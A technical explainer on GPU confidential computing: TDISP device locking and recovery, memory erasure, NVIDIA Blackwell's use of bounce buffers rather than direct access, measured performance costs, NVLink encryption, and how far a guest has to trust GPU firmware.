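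1. The application stops sending work and discards any output that the GPU had not finished writing.
2. The guest detaches the driver. This may be difficult if the driver waits for answers from a GPU that no longer gives any, so the driver has to recognise a dead device.
3. The guest writes to `unlock`, which stops the interface and clears the GPU.
4. The guest locks the GPU, checks fresh evidence and accepts it, exactly as it did the first time.
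5. The guest loads the driver, sends the weights again and resumes from its last saved checkpoint.

A guest may still need the fourth step when the same GPU comes back with the same certificate. Williams regards a new signature from that certificate as necessary but often insufficient, because some guests also want to check the measurements and the interface report. Other guests may not want automatic recovery and would treat the loss of the SPDM session as final.

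For guests that do want it, Gunthorpe listed four ways for the kernel to recognise a returning device, starting with the stored digests that Williams had suggested:

- The kernel requires an exact match with the digests of the approved evidence.
- The device's driver compares the old and new evidence, ignoring the parts that change at every start.
- The user supplies a small program that the kernel runs on the evidence. Linux already has a mechanism for this, called BPF.
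- A standards body defines a "same device" test that works for every compliant device.

An exact match is the simplest of these to trust, but it would fail whenever a harmless value changed between starts. The driver could tolerate such changes, but the check on whether its device is genuine would then depend partly on the driver itself. Williams agreed with all four and wanted to offer them as options instead of fixing one policy in the kernel.

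None of this existed when they discussed it. The abstract for the 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference session *Confidential Devices (TEE I/O)* listed recovery as work to follow basic support, and in February 2026 Williams still placed it outside the first phase. Gunthorpe also suggested that the kernel notify programs when an SPDM session is lost, so that they would not have to keep checking, but Williams left that for later too.

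The slow default interrupts the job, but it keeps a TDISP guest from unknowingly using a replaced device after a recovery. When Linux authenticates a device over SPDM without TDISP, Williams's plan is for the kernel to keep using the device after a recovery, and only a program that checks regularly could discover that someone had replaced it.

### Handing the GPU back

For a planned removal, the guest copies out its results, stops its jobs and detaches the driver. It then writes to `unlock`, after which the host can assign the GPU to someone else.

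Because TDISP protects code and execution state as well as data, the erasure that precedes CONFIG_UNLOCKED has to reach well beyond the model weights on a GPU:

- prompts, outputs and intermediate results in the GPU's main memory;
- copies of any of these in caches, on-chip memory and registers;
- the programs the guest loaded onto the GPU, and any commands still in its queues;
- keys that the GPU holds for that guest alone.

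The SPDM session and the link keys can remain because they belong to the whole device. On the processor's side, the TSM must withdraw the GPU's access to the first guest's private memory before the interface starts for a second guest. Otherwise, the second guest could direct the GPU to read that memory.

The first guest can confirm that the interface has stopped, but it has to rely on the GPU to have erased its memory. The guest's driver could overwrite the weights before detaching, which would reduce what a faulty erasure leaves behind, although software may not be able to reach every cache and register. If the host takes the GPU back by force, the guest has no chance to overwrite anything.

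A GPU that fails to erase its memory endangers the previous guest's data. The next guest will check the GPU's firmware before using it, but the previous guest's only safeguard is the firmware check it made before accepting the GPU.

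## Do Blackwell GPUs in service use TDISP?

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, support TDISP in hardware. Up to June 2026, though, whenever NVIDIA or an independent tester described how data reached these GPUs in practice, they said it went through bounce buffers. NVIDIA's announcements between then and December 2026 do not show whether this has changed.

### What the hardware supports and what NVIDIA has released

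In their August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list direct access through TDISP and IDE as an option for guests with one Blackwell GPU or up to eight, given "supported firmware and driver releases". But later in the paper, they write that systems with B100 or B200 GPUs can use this method "in the future". The two passages are consistent if the chips were ready but the software was not.

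*NVIDIA Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* (NVIDIA, 2025), from the same month, covers software that customers could install. It lists general support for the B200 and adds the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, both "with a Bounce Buffer", and it lists no TDISP mode. Servers with AMD processors needed only Linux kernel 6.11, and TDISP support for Linux guests was still a series of proposed patches at the time.

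That release allowed one GPU per guest, a limit that NVIDIA called temporary but kept in its *Secure AI Operations Guide* of November 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). The guide recommends version 3.5.0 or later of the OpenSSL software encryption library because it encrypts faster, and adds that designs based on bounce buffers benefit most. This advice would matter much less if hardware on the link encrypted the data. The guide also rules out Multi-Instance GPU, NVIDIA's method of dividing one GPU into several, so confidential guests had to take whole GPUs, even though TDISP lets guests share a device through separate interfaces.

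NVIDIA later added support for several GPUs per guest. In an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer could not get NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA GPUs, to work in a confidential guest with eight GPUs. The customer was told that an upcoming release would support encrypted NVLink on the B200, and a user later reported running eight B200s with it on the 590 driver. By May 2026, NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential-containers software listed the B200 and the newer B300, each with one or several GPUs per guest. A guest with more than one GPU must be assigned all the GPUs in the server. The notes do not mention TDISP.

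Encrypted NVLink, which the white paper had also described, thus reached working servers within about a year. TDISP took longer on at least one system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai, reported in June 2026 that TDISP depends on hardware and driver support that is "not yet shipping on this stack". The stack was a two-socket Intel Xeon 6767P server with TDX, eight B200s and NVIDIA driver 595.71.05. The driver was recent, with a release date of 28 April according to NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026).

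Their statement covers only that combination of hardware and software. Someone may have run TDISP on a different combination, such as a server with AMD processors or an unreleased NVIDIA driver.

### How the June 2026 benchmark found bounce buffers

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on the same server, with the same disks and GPUs. In one run, the virtual machine was a TDX guest and the GPU was in confidential mode. In the other, both protections were off. The difference between the runs is the combined performance loss from protecting the processor and the GPU. They restarted the system between runs because one job could leave a GPU in a state that slowed the next job. An early run without a restart showed a 16% loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%.

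NVIDIA's driver keeps its own bounce buffers in shared memory, separate from SWIOTLB, the Linux kernel's bounce-buffer pool. The kernel can log each use of SWIOTLB, and during the tests this log recorded disk and network traffic but nothing from the GPU. The lack of GPU entries therefore doesn't show that the GPU was reading private memory directly. To confirm that the driver was using its own buffers, the testers watched OpenSSL's decryption function while the GPU sent 8.25 GiB of data to the guest. They counted 17,505 calls of about 517 KB each, which matched the size of the driver's buffers.

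To use TDISP, a customer would also need a changed NVIDIA driver. The proposed Linux patches let an accepted device bypass SWIOTLB, but that alone would not remove NVIDIA's buffers. The driver would also have to give the GPU the address of private memory and stop doing its own encryption.

Encryption in software limits how fast data can move. Large copies reached about 10 GB/s in either direction, while a single processor core can encrypt at most about 13.9 GB/s with the same algorithm. NVIDIA's driver uses only one core at a time for each GPU, so adding threads does not help: copies to the GPU ran at 10.2 GB/s with one thread and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. Small copies are much less efficient because each one needs a fixed setup time of 3 to 6 microseconds. At 4 KB per copy, the rate was 0.13 GB/s.

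Without protection, the same server copied data to the GPU at 51.6 GB/s. The paper compares this with a protected rate of 3.5 GB/s, but elsewhere it reports a protected rate about three times as high and does not explain the difference. Copying 100 GB of model weights would take about 2 seconds without protection, 10 seconds at the higher protected rate and 29 seconds at the lower one. A server normally copies the weights only once, since they then stay in the GPU's memory.

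### What protection costs in practice

The slowdown of a whole job depends heavily on the serving software and the workload. These are the main results from the eight B200s:

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, unpatched software | 34 to 39% |
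| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The figures of 1.5% and 3% come from tests of MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%. The paper's headline range for training, 10 to 13%, excludes the 8-bit run, and it recommends 16-bit numbers for confidential training.

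NVIDIA measured somewhat higher losses for inference in its own test, reported in its 2026 post on AI security. On a server with B300 GPUs, the same driver and Intel TDX, throughput was 1.0 to 7.5% lower with protection on. The loss averaged about 5% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and about 3% with prompts of 8,192. NVIDIA's headline figure of "up to 98%" of normal performance is therefore closer to the best results than to the average. The post does not mention TDISP.

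The large losses on a single GPU came from SGLang, a program that serves language models. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy passes through the bounce buffers and SGLang waits for it to finish, leaving the GPU idle. With 64 simultaneous requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%, and throughput fell by 39%. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, the same as without confidential mode. As of June 2026, this change was not yet standard in the released serving programs, so an operator who installed one without the patch could lose a third of the GPU's output.

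Protection also delays the start of work on the GPU. GPU programs consist of small routines called kernels (unrelated to the Linux kernel), which the driver submits one after another. On one B200, each submission took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, an increase of about 12 microseconds. In an eight-GPU configuration, the increase was about 31 microseconds.

A difference of 12 microseconds matters because a model may need nearly two hundred submissions for each round of tokens. The testers imitated one such round with 181 submissions, which took 2.64 milliseconds without protection and 6.36 with it. When they recorded the whole sequence as a CUDA graph, which the driver can submit all at once, the round took 2.50 milliseconds without protection and 2.59 with it.

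The paper explains the time that protection added in this test by multiplying the number of submissions by 12 microseconds. That accounts for only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added to the round without a graph. The formula fits better for vLLM, another serving program, where about 185 submissions per round account for nearly all of the added 2.28 milliseconds. Twelve microseconds is best read as a minimum, as the paper advises.

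### Which of these costs could TDISP remove?

Direct access would move encryption from software to the link hardware, so some of the measured costs would disappear. Others have a different cause:

| Cost | Would direct access remove it? |
|---|---|
| Encryption on one processor core | Yes |
| Copying data into and out of shared memory | Yes |
| Waiting for each token to come back | Probably, but software patches already do |
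| Slower kernel submission | Uncertain |
| Encryption of NVLink traffic between GPUs | No |
| No direct transfers between GPU and network card | Partly, if the network card and platform support it |

Direct access would most clearly help with loading models and with jobs that keep moving data between processor and GPU. For example, some operators store part of a conversation's intermediate data in the server's main memory to free up space on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid advise against this in confidential mode because every transfer would go through the slow encrypted path. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect direct access to be faster than bounce buffers but give no measurements, so how close it would come to 51.6 GB/s is unknown.

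For ordinary inference on one GPU, TDISP would improve little if the software is well configured, because patches and CUDA graphs already bring the performance loss below 1%. TDISP might still help operators who use unmodified software, since a direct copy would not need a special thread to hide the delay.

The slowdown from kernel submission is harder to predict. In confidential mode, the driver sends commands over an encrypted channel to the GPU System Processor, a small control processor on the GPU. In its post, NVIDIA attributes the slowdown to encryption and launch overhead together and gives no figure for either. For the H100, Gu and colleagues attributed it to a firewall around the control processor and to the SPDM session, rather than to encrypting large amounts of data.

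Under TDISP, the driver could write commands to protected registers, and the link hardware would encrypt them. This would remove any delay from encrypting commands in software. But the firewall delay could remain if the GPU's firmware still had to inspect each command, and NVIDIA might also keep its own encrypted channel on top of IDE. Running the same submission test on a TDISP system would show which delays remain.

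The answer matters most for software that submits many separate kernels. In the vLLM test, with eight requests at a time, protection reduced output from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Nearly all of that loss would disappear if TDISP removed all the submission overhead, but customers would still depend on CUDA graphs if it left the command path unchanged.

A few restrictions would probably remain as well. NVIDIA disables detailed kernel profiling and some timers in confidential mode because they could reveal information about a guest's work, a risk that encrypting the link in hardware does not remove.

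### Why NVLink lies outside TDISP

TDISP's BIND_P2P flag allows direct traffic between two PCI Express devices, but AMD's and Intel's early platforms do not support it. The flag would not cover NVLink even on a platform that supported it.

TDISP's rules apply only to PCI Express packets, which contain the T bit and the stream number. NVLink is a separate connection with its own hardware, and data that one GPU sends to another over NVLink does not travel in these packets. IDE therefore does not encrypt that data, and the processor cannot check it.

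NVIDIA therefore has to protect NVLink by its own means. In eight-GPU Hopper systems it leaves this traffic unencrypted, even in the mode meant for confidential guests. Blackwell has encryption hardware for NVLink, which the reply in the forum thread describes as running at or near full speed. The June 2026 measurements show a moderate cost:

- Bandwidth fell by about 11% when the GPU's dedicated copying hardware moved the data, and by about 18% when its computing units did.
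- A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.
- An all-reduce, in which the GPUs combine their partial results, slowed from 185 to 156 GB/s. The paper gives this as a 10% loss, but its own figures work out to about 16%.

How much this slows a model depends on how the operator divides it among the GPUs. With tensor parallelism, every GPU computes part of each layer, and the GPUs combine their results before starting the next layer, which produces a lot of NVLink traffic. When the testers ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight, the loss from protection fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and the four GPUs still delivered 94% of the output of eight.

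Long prompts can make the effect larger or smaller. In a test that split part of each layer across two GPUs, the loss grew from 9% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with prompts of about 32,000. For a second model, divided without tensor parallelism, the loss fell from 11% to 2% with longer prompts. The models and the number of GPUs also differed, so the division of work may not explain the whole contrast, but the results are consistent with the amount of data that each arrangement sends over NVLink. The paper attributes the slowdown in training entirely to communication between GPUs, so TDISP would not reduce it.

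The TDISP interface report has no standard field for NVLink. A guest could lock, check and accept eight GPUs correctly and still not know from their reports whether the NVLink connections between them were encrypted. It would need to get that information from NVIDIA's own attestation and driver.

Traffic to other servers raises a similar problem. On ordinary systems, GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 list it as incompatible with confidential mode, and it was still unavailable on the system tested in June 2026. Data has to go from the GPU to the processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the second GPU. This makes it harder to use one group of servers to read prompts and another to generate answers, because large amounts of intermediate data must move between them.

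Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to become available inside the guest's protection once both the GPU and the network card support TDISP. AMD's and Intel's early designs complicate this because they limit direct traffic between devices. On Intel's first platform, the processor would have to decrypt and re-encrypt each packet passing between the two devices, but this route would still avoid the staging copies in shared memory and the encryption on a single core.

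### Rubin GPUs and Confidential Bare Metal

NVIDIA presented the Vera Rubin NVL72 at the CES trade show in 2026. It is a rack with 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera processors and 72 GPUs from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every bus, including NVLink. That does not establish that it uses TDISP, since a maker can encrypt a link without using TDISP to lock and accept the devices on it.

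On 4 December 2026, NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* described the rack as a single security domain covering GPUs, processors and the connections between them. The page attributes the rack's speed to NVLink and to NVLink-C2C, NVIDIA's connection between processor and GPU chips. If most data between processor and GPU travels over NVLink-C2C, encryption of PCI Express matters less for performance in these racks. It may matter more in the Rubin systems with x86 processors, such as Intel's and AMD's server chips. The page lists confidential computing on Rubin, Blackwell and Hopper but does not mention TDISP.

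NVIDIA also introduced Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, according to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets AI developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by a cloud provider or another company, without dividing them into virtual machines. The developer manages the software, while hardware isolation, attestation and access controls protect the model and data. According to NVIDIA's product page, customers operate and verify the environment themselves, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary.

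The same announcement extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and to x86-based Rubin systems with eight GPUs. Google Cloud extended its support to instances that use GB300 NVL72 racks. Cohere, an AI company, planned to use Confidential Bare Metal in its Model Vault service.

Neither the product page nor the news report states whether Confidential Bare Metal uses TDISP. TDISP's usual roles fit it poorly because the protocol is designed for a guest that distrusts the hypervisor beneath it, while on a dedicated server the customer's own operating system runs directly on the hardware. NVIDIA could still use SPDM to check the GPU and IDE to encrypt the link, with or without TDISP's interface states. Confidential virtual machines, which NVIDIA still offers as a separate option, are a clearer case for TDISP.

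A customer can find out which method a Blackwell guest uses without relying on announcements. Heavy use of OpenSSL by the GPU driver is a strong sign of bounce buffers. On the B200 system, encryption kept about three quarters of one processor core busy during a large copy, and the rate stayed near 10 GB/s. On a guest with the proposed Linux interface, a GPU that uses TDISP should also appear as locked and accepted before its driver starts.

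## How much must the guest trust the GPU's firmware?

A guest that accepts even one of a GPU's interfaces adds the device's whole Device Security Manager (DSM) to its trusted computing base, so it can't accept one part of the GPU's firmware and reject the rest. TDISP lets the manufacturer decide which hardware and firmware make up the DSM. In practice, any firmware that can read the guest's data or switch off its protection belongs to the DSM, even if the manufacturer doesn't label it that way.

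TDISP also makes a firmware flaw more dangerous than it was with bounce buffers. In that design, malicious firmware could steal the weights and prompts the guest sends to the GPU, but it could not read the rest of the guest's memory. An accepted TDISP GPU can read and write the guest's private memory. The TSM confines it to the memory mapped for that guest, but this may include the guest's code and the keys it uses for unrelated purposes, so a flaw could expose the whole virtual machine.

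### What the guest relies on the DSM to do

Intel's device guide sets out the duties of a DSM in some detail. The guest can check very few of them itself:

| Duty | What the DSM must do | What the guest can check |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keep each interface's data away from other interfaces and from the rest of the device | Nothing directly |
| Honest reports | Record measurements and describe the configuration accurately | Whether the reports match reference values and policy |
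| Detecting changes | Move the interface to ERROR if a locked setting changes | The current state, as the DSM reports it |
| Erasure | Clear the guest's data after a stop, a reset or a data error | Nothing, though it can overwrite some data first |
| Key protection | Keep the link keys and the device's private key secret, both in storage and in use | Nothing directly |
| Debug access | Keep debugging features from exposing the guest's data | The debug state, if the device reports it |

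When a GPU detects corrupted data, it may record details of the error in a log or diagnostic register. Those details can contain a fragment of the data, so the DSM must clear them too. It must also keep secrets from leaking when the device saves power, and it has 10 milliseconds to make a set of link keys unreadable after the TSM tells it to stop using them.

Intel requires that debug features never compromise a guest's data, but it only recommends that the device report an enabled debug mode or an attached debugger. A missing report could therefore mean either that debugging is off or that the device doesn't report debugging. To be safe, the guest should require evidence that debugging is off.

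Most entries in the last column depend on information from the DSM itself. The hardware root of trust reduces this dependence because, on an H100 for example, altered early firmware can't keep the old attestation key. This protects the record of what the GPU loaded, but doesn't guarantee that everything the loaded firmware later reports is true.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

For a customer, signatures and certificates are evidence that the manufacturer issued a GPU's firmware, and a match with the published reference values is evidence that the firmware is a known version. Neither shows that it has no exploitable flaw, because a flawed release also matches its own reference values. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the H100 study, likewise notes that secure boot guarantees authentic firmware, which may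 still be vulnerable or revoked.

NVIDIA's signed code has had serious flaws recently. In May 2026 the company fixed 14 vulnerabilities in its graphics drivers and related software, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The most severe, CVE-2026-24187, was rated 8.8 out of 10. It was a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed, and it could let an attacker run code or steal data. The flaw was in the driver rather than the GPU's firmware, but a confidential guest has to trust both.

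A flaw in the system firmware of the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop AI computer, followed in August. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026), an entry in a Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes an out-of-bounds write that a privileged attacker could use to run code or tamper with data. The flaw has a severity score of 8.2. NVIDIA credits Alex Matrosov, an outside researcher, with reporting it and three others from 2026.

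The two bulletins are evidence that memory errors get through NVIDIA's testing into signed releases. On a rented server, the host may also have the privileged access that the DGX Spark flaw requires. But neither bulletin concerns the security firmware of a data-centre GPU, so they don't show that any TDISP guest was at risk.

Measurements are also limited because they usually describe code as it was loaded. An attacker who exploits a memory error in running firmware can change its behaviour without changing the recorded digest. In October 2026, NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium demonstrated a related problem for AI servers. According to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), they showed how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. In one example, the researchers altered a model's weights, according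 to *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026). Eclypsium calls the difference between the verified model and the one that produces answers an "integrity gap".

This demonstration has limited bearing on TDISP. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host machine that runs the model, with its operating system and graphics drivers, but a confidential guest already keeps the host out of its memory. A TDISP guest would be at risk if an attacker took over the GPU's firmware, which could then change the model's weights after every check had passed.

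### Firmware updates while a guest is running

Some devices can install new firmware without a reset. This lets an operator patch many GPUs without interrupting customers' jobs, but it also means that a GPU may be running different firmware an hour after the guest checked it.

Two settings decide what happens. The SPDM session has a termination policy, which determines whether a firmware update must end the session. The lock request has the NO_FW_UPDATE flag. Intel's guide combines them as follows:

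| Must an update end the session? | NO_FW_UPDATE | Result for a locked interface |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | An update ends the SPDM session, which puts the interface into ERROR |
| Yes | 1 | The device refuses updates |
| No | 0 | The device may update its firmware and keep the session open |
| No | 1 | The device refuses updates |

The third row describes the dangerous case for a guest. The session survives, the link stays encrypted and the interface may stay in RUN, so nothing prompts the guest to check again. Intel requires devices that support this kind of update to keep the session and the encrypted stream alive. It recommends, but doesn't require, that they report fresh measurements afterwards and indicate whether any measurements changed while the TSM was reading them.

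On AMD's systems, the host chooses the firmware-update flag, so a guest that wants the firmware to stay the same should check the firmware-update bit in the interface report. The bit is also clearer than Intel's table because it covers both CONFIG_LOCKED and RUN, while the table mentions only CONFIG_LOCKED.

Guests sharing a GPU may disagree about whether to allow firmware updates. The flag is set for a single interface, but all the interfaces depend on the same device firmware, so one guest's lock would presumably delay an urgent patch for all the others.

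### How a device blocks old firmware

In a rollback attack, the host weakens a GPU without forging a signature, by installing an old signed release with a known flaw.

The usual defence is a security version number. The manufacturer raises this number when a release fixes a security flaw, and the device won't run firmware numbered below its minimum. Intel requires devices to check the number at startup and to protect updates against rollback, following guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute. Intel also recommends including the number in the device's measurements.

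The device's check works only if the manufacturer raises the security version number and the device has stored the new minimum. A GPU that has been in storage since before the fix might still accept the old release. A guest that enforces its own minimum version would reject that release. This policy is easier to maintain than a list of accepted digests because "version 7 or higher" already allows version 8, whereas someone would have to add version 8's digest to the list.

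On the H100, the guest influences which firmware version runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), the GPU's control processor, because NVIDIA usually ships that firmware with its driver, which the guest chooses. According to Gu and colleagues, the guest's driver extracts two firmware images and puts them in unprotected memory. Another processor on the GPU checks the signature on the smaller image, which then loads and checks the larger one. However, the host can still alter firmware stored on the GPU itself.

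This arrangement would fit awkwardly with TDISP because the guest has to lock and check the GPU while no driver is attached, so the DSM must already be running. If the GSP were part of the DSM and its firmware arrived only with the driver, the guest would be checking an incomplete DSM. Loading the rest later would also be the kind of change NO_FW_UPDATE is meant to prevent. NVIDIA could avoid the problem by running the DSM on a different processor, or by having the driver load the firmware and detach before the lock.

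### If the manufacturer revokes a version during a job

TDISP has no message to notify a guest that the manufacturer has announced a serious flaw in the GPU's firmware. If the announcement comes three weeks into a training job, the interface stays in RUN, and the signatures on the GPU's earlier evidence remain valid. Unless software in the guest regularly checks for revocations and new reference values, the job will continue on firmware that no new guest would accept.

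How quickly the guest should react depends on the flaw. If the attacker needs only what the host already has, such as access to the GPU's unprotected registers, the guest should stop as soon as it can. If the attacker needs to run programs on the same GPU and the guest has the whole GPU to itself, the job could reasonably continue to its next checkpoint. A sensible procedure would be:

1. The guest stops sending new prompts, data and keys to the GPU, and the key broker stops releasing keys to guests with the revoked version.
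2. The guest saves a checkpoint and encrypts it before it leaves private memory.
3. The guest's driver overwrites the weights and other data on the GPU, because the official erasure depends on the flawed firmware.
4. The guest hands the GPU back, and the host installs the new firmware and resets the GPU.
5. The guest repeats its checks with a higher minimum version and resumes from the checkpoint.

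The guest should also consider replacing any keys that were in memory the GPU could reach, since an update can't undo an earlier theft.

Updating the firmware without a reset would save time but is less secure. If an attacker has already taken over the old firmware, that firmware might interfere with the update or falsely report that it was installed. Resetting the GPU so that it boots from read-only code removes most of this risk.

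Some operators patch slowly for practical reasons. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company that maintains Dell servers for a financial customer asks whether it must install the May 2026 driver fix. The servers have no outside network connection, and the company has no enterprise support contract with NVIDIA. A confidential guest on such a server would have trouble learning about a revocation. If the host refuses to install a fix, the guest can only stop using the GPU.

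### Sharing one GPU between guests

When several guests share a GPU, the processor controls which guests can reach each interface, but only the DSM keeps them apart inside the GPU. It has to separate their memory, caches, command queues and running programs, and a mistake in separating any of these could let one guest read another's prompts.

NVIDIA designed the H100's protections mainly to keep out the host. Up to about 90% of the GPU's memory can form a single Compute Protected Region, which the host can't access. After a compute unit has used this region, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside the region, so it can't copy secrets there. But a single protected region doesn't separate two guests that both have data in it. The guests would need further boundaries inside it, and each would have to trust the firmware that manages those boundaries.

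NVIDIA avoided this problem in its 2025 confidential computing software by assigning only whole GPUs. A customer who has a choice should use a whole GPU, because the guest then needs isolation only from the tenants before and after it. Each tenant's data must still be completely erased before the next tenant starts, but this rules out attacks that require running code on the GPU at the same time as the guest.

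Rowhammer attacks illustrate that danger. A program can flip bits in memory rows it has no permission to write by repeatedly reading certain neighbouring rows. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covered such attacks in May, including GDDRHammer. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported in August that a newer attack, GPUThor, gets past the memory's error correction and can give the attacker full control of the host.

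The A6000 is a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use another type, so the result doesn't carry over to them directly. But it shows a problem that no firmware check can detect, since the GPU's firmware can be genuine, current and correctly written while its memory chips still let accesses to one part of memory corrupt data in neighbouring parts.

### What an outside study found in NVIDIA's design

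The most detailed independent evidence comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who studied the H100 with bounce buffers. They first released the study in 2025 and presented a revised version at the MLSys conference in 2026.

Most of the system is closed, so the researchers had to infer much of its design. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, replaced the OpenSSL encryption library with a version that recorded each call, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. They also dumped shared memory from the host to find out what an attacker there would see.

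They identified four kinds of engine that share the security work:

- The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the firmware that follows.
- The GSP manages the GPU and agrees on keys with the guest's driver.
- The Secure Processor, called SEC2, verifies signed commands, decrypts data and erases memory.
- The copy engines move data and encrypt or decrypt it on the way.

The GPU uses 44 keys to protect traffic with the guest, 32 of them for its copy engines. The sources disagree on some basic points, including which component produces the attestation report. In NVIDIA's patents it is SEC2, while in an NVIDIA talk it is the Foundation Security Processor. Gu and colleagues note that both are inside the trusted boundary, so the difference doesn't affect the security of the result. But it does show that an outsider can establish little about the component that signs the evidence.

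Gu and colleagues tested the firewall between the host and the GPU's registers by reading all 16 MB of the register range in steps of 4 bytes, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, roughly 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 did, and 99.78% returned zero. The slides for their talk describe this as hiding 99.78% of the control registers, which overstates it a little, because a zero may also mean that no register exists at that address. The firewall clearly blocks a great deal, but the purpose of the 1,042 visible values is not public, and the researchers ask NVIDIA to explain why they have to be visible.

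They then examined six routes by which the driver and the GPU exchange data:

| Route | What the host can see or change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Queue positions and message headers, but not the encrypted contents | Reveals activity and might let the host reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | How long each transfer takes | May reveal the size of a transfer |
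| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that moves when the GPU logs a fault | Low risk, since faults are rare |
| Unified memory, which shares addresses between processor and GPU | Queue pointers and completion signals of one setup channel | Might redirect the GPU to other commands, but it checks their signatures |
| Erasing memory | The erase commands and the signals that report completion | Reveals erasures and lets the host tamper with the signals |
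| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running GPU programs | Unknown | The main software is closed |

A small design choice makes the command queue easier for an attacker to find. The driver keeps a table of the queue's page addresses in shared memory, and the table's first entry is its own address. A host can therefore find the table by scanning memory for a page that begins with that page's own address. It can then follow the other 128 entries to the queues and read which messages are active. Message headers also reveal how many queue slots a command occupies, and for commands that need more than one, this is often enough to guess the type.

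In the transfer test, the researchers recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Timing therefore gives the host a rough indication of a transfer's size, which reveals far less than the data itself would.

The researchers did not recover model weights or prompts, or take over the GPU, in any of their experiments. The design raises the concern that commands could be reordered, but they did not carry out such an attack from start to finish. Their conclusion that the system secures bulk data but not always the context around it fits the evidence. They could offer only informed guesses about CUDA, which handles weights and prompts directly.

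The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but neither version of the paper mentions a reply. They noticed that newer drivers use separate keys for erasing memory, whereas older drivers reused a key from another channel. One of the new keys is for encryption and was still unused, so NVIDIA may be preparing to encrypt the erase commands. The paper doesn't connect this change to their report.

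### Which of these findings would apply to TDISP

Many of the exposed items were in shared memory because the H100 can't reach the guest's private memory. With TDISP, NVIDIA could move the command queues and completion signals into private memory, where the host could no longer read or change them. Gu and colleagues see this as an advantage because, with bounce buffers, programmers have to decide for each piece of data whether to protect it, and they can miss some.

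The improvement depends on NVIDIA rewriting that part of its driver. A driver that used TDISP for large transfers but left its old queues in shared memory would have the same leaks as before. Timing may also remain visible, since encrypting a packet doesn't hide when it was sent.

The 1,042 visible registers are harder to judge. TDISP requires the GPU to reject the host's access to protected ranges, so the host could no longer reach any registers in those ranges. Registers in unprotected ranges would stay visible, and the guest would still need documentation from NVIDIA to know what they do.

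The firmware remains closed under TDISP, which specifies a DSM's external behavior but doesn't require the manufacturer to publish the DSM's code. NVIDIA has also changed the design since the H100. Its driver code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, which the researchers interpret as a sign that NVIDIA is moving early security work into SEC2. Conclusions about the H100's individual processors may therefore not hold for a Blackwell GPU that runs TDISP.

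### Does the GPU need so much trusted firmware?

The argument for trusting GPU firmware is that a GPU has to compute on plaintext, so something on the chip must hold the keys, control access to memory and erase the data afterwards. NVIDIA builds these functions into Blackwell's hardware and anchors them in a hardware root of trust. Customers already accept closed components from processor makers, since a guest on an AMD server depends on the firmware of the AMD Secure Processor. On this view, GPU firmware is another such component, and signatures and measurements control it.

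Critics object to the amount of code in the GSP's firmware. It took over much of the work of starting and managing the GPU from the driver, so it does far more than protect data. Gu and colleagues extracted 1,588 command types for the interface between the driver and the GSP, whereas TDISP itself needs only a handful of messages. A guest may never use most of these commands, but the GSP needs code to handle each one it accepts, and that code could contain an error. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) makes a broader complaint about chips that nobody audits, citing GPU memory exploits, ways around server firmware protections and counterfeit chips.

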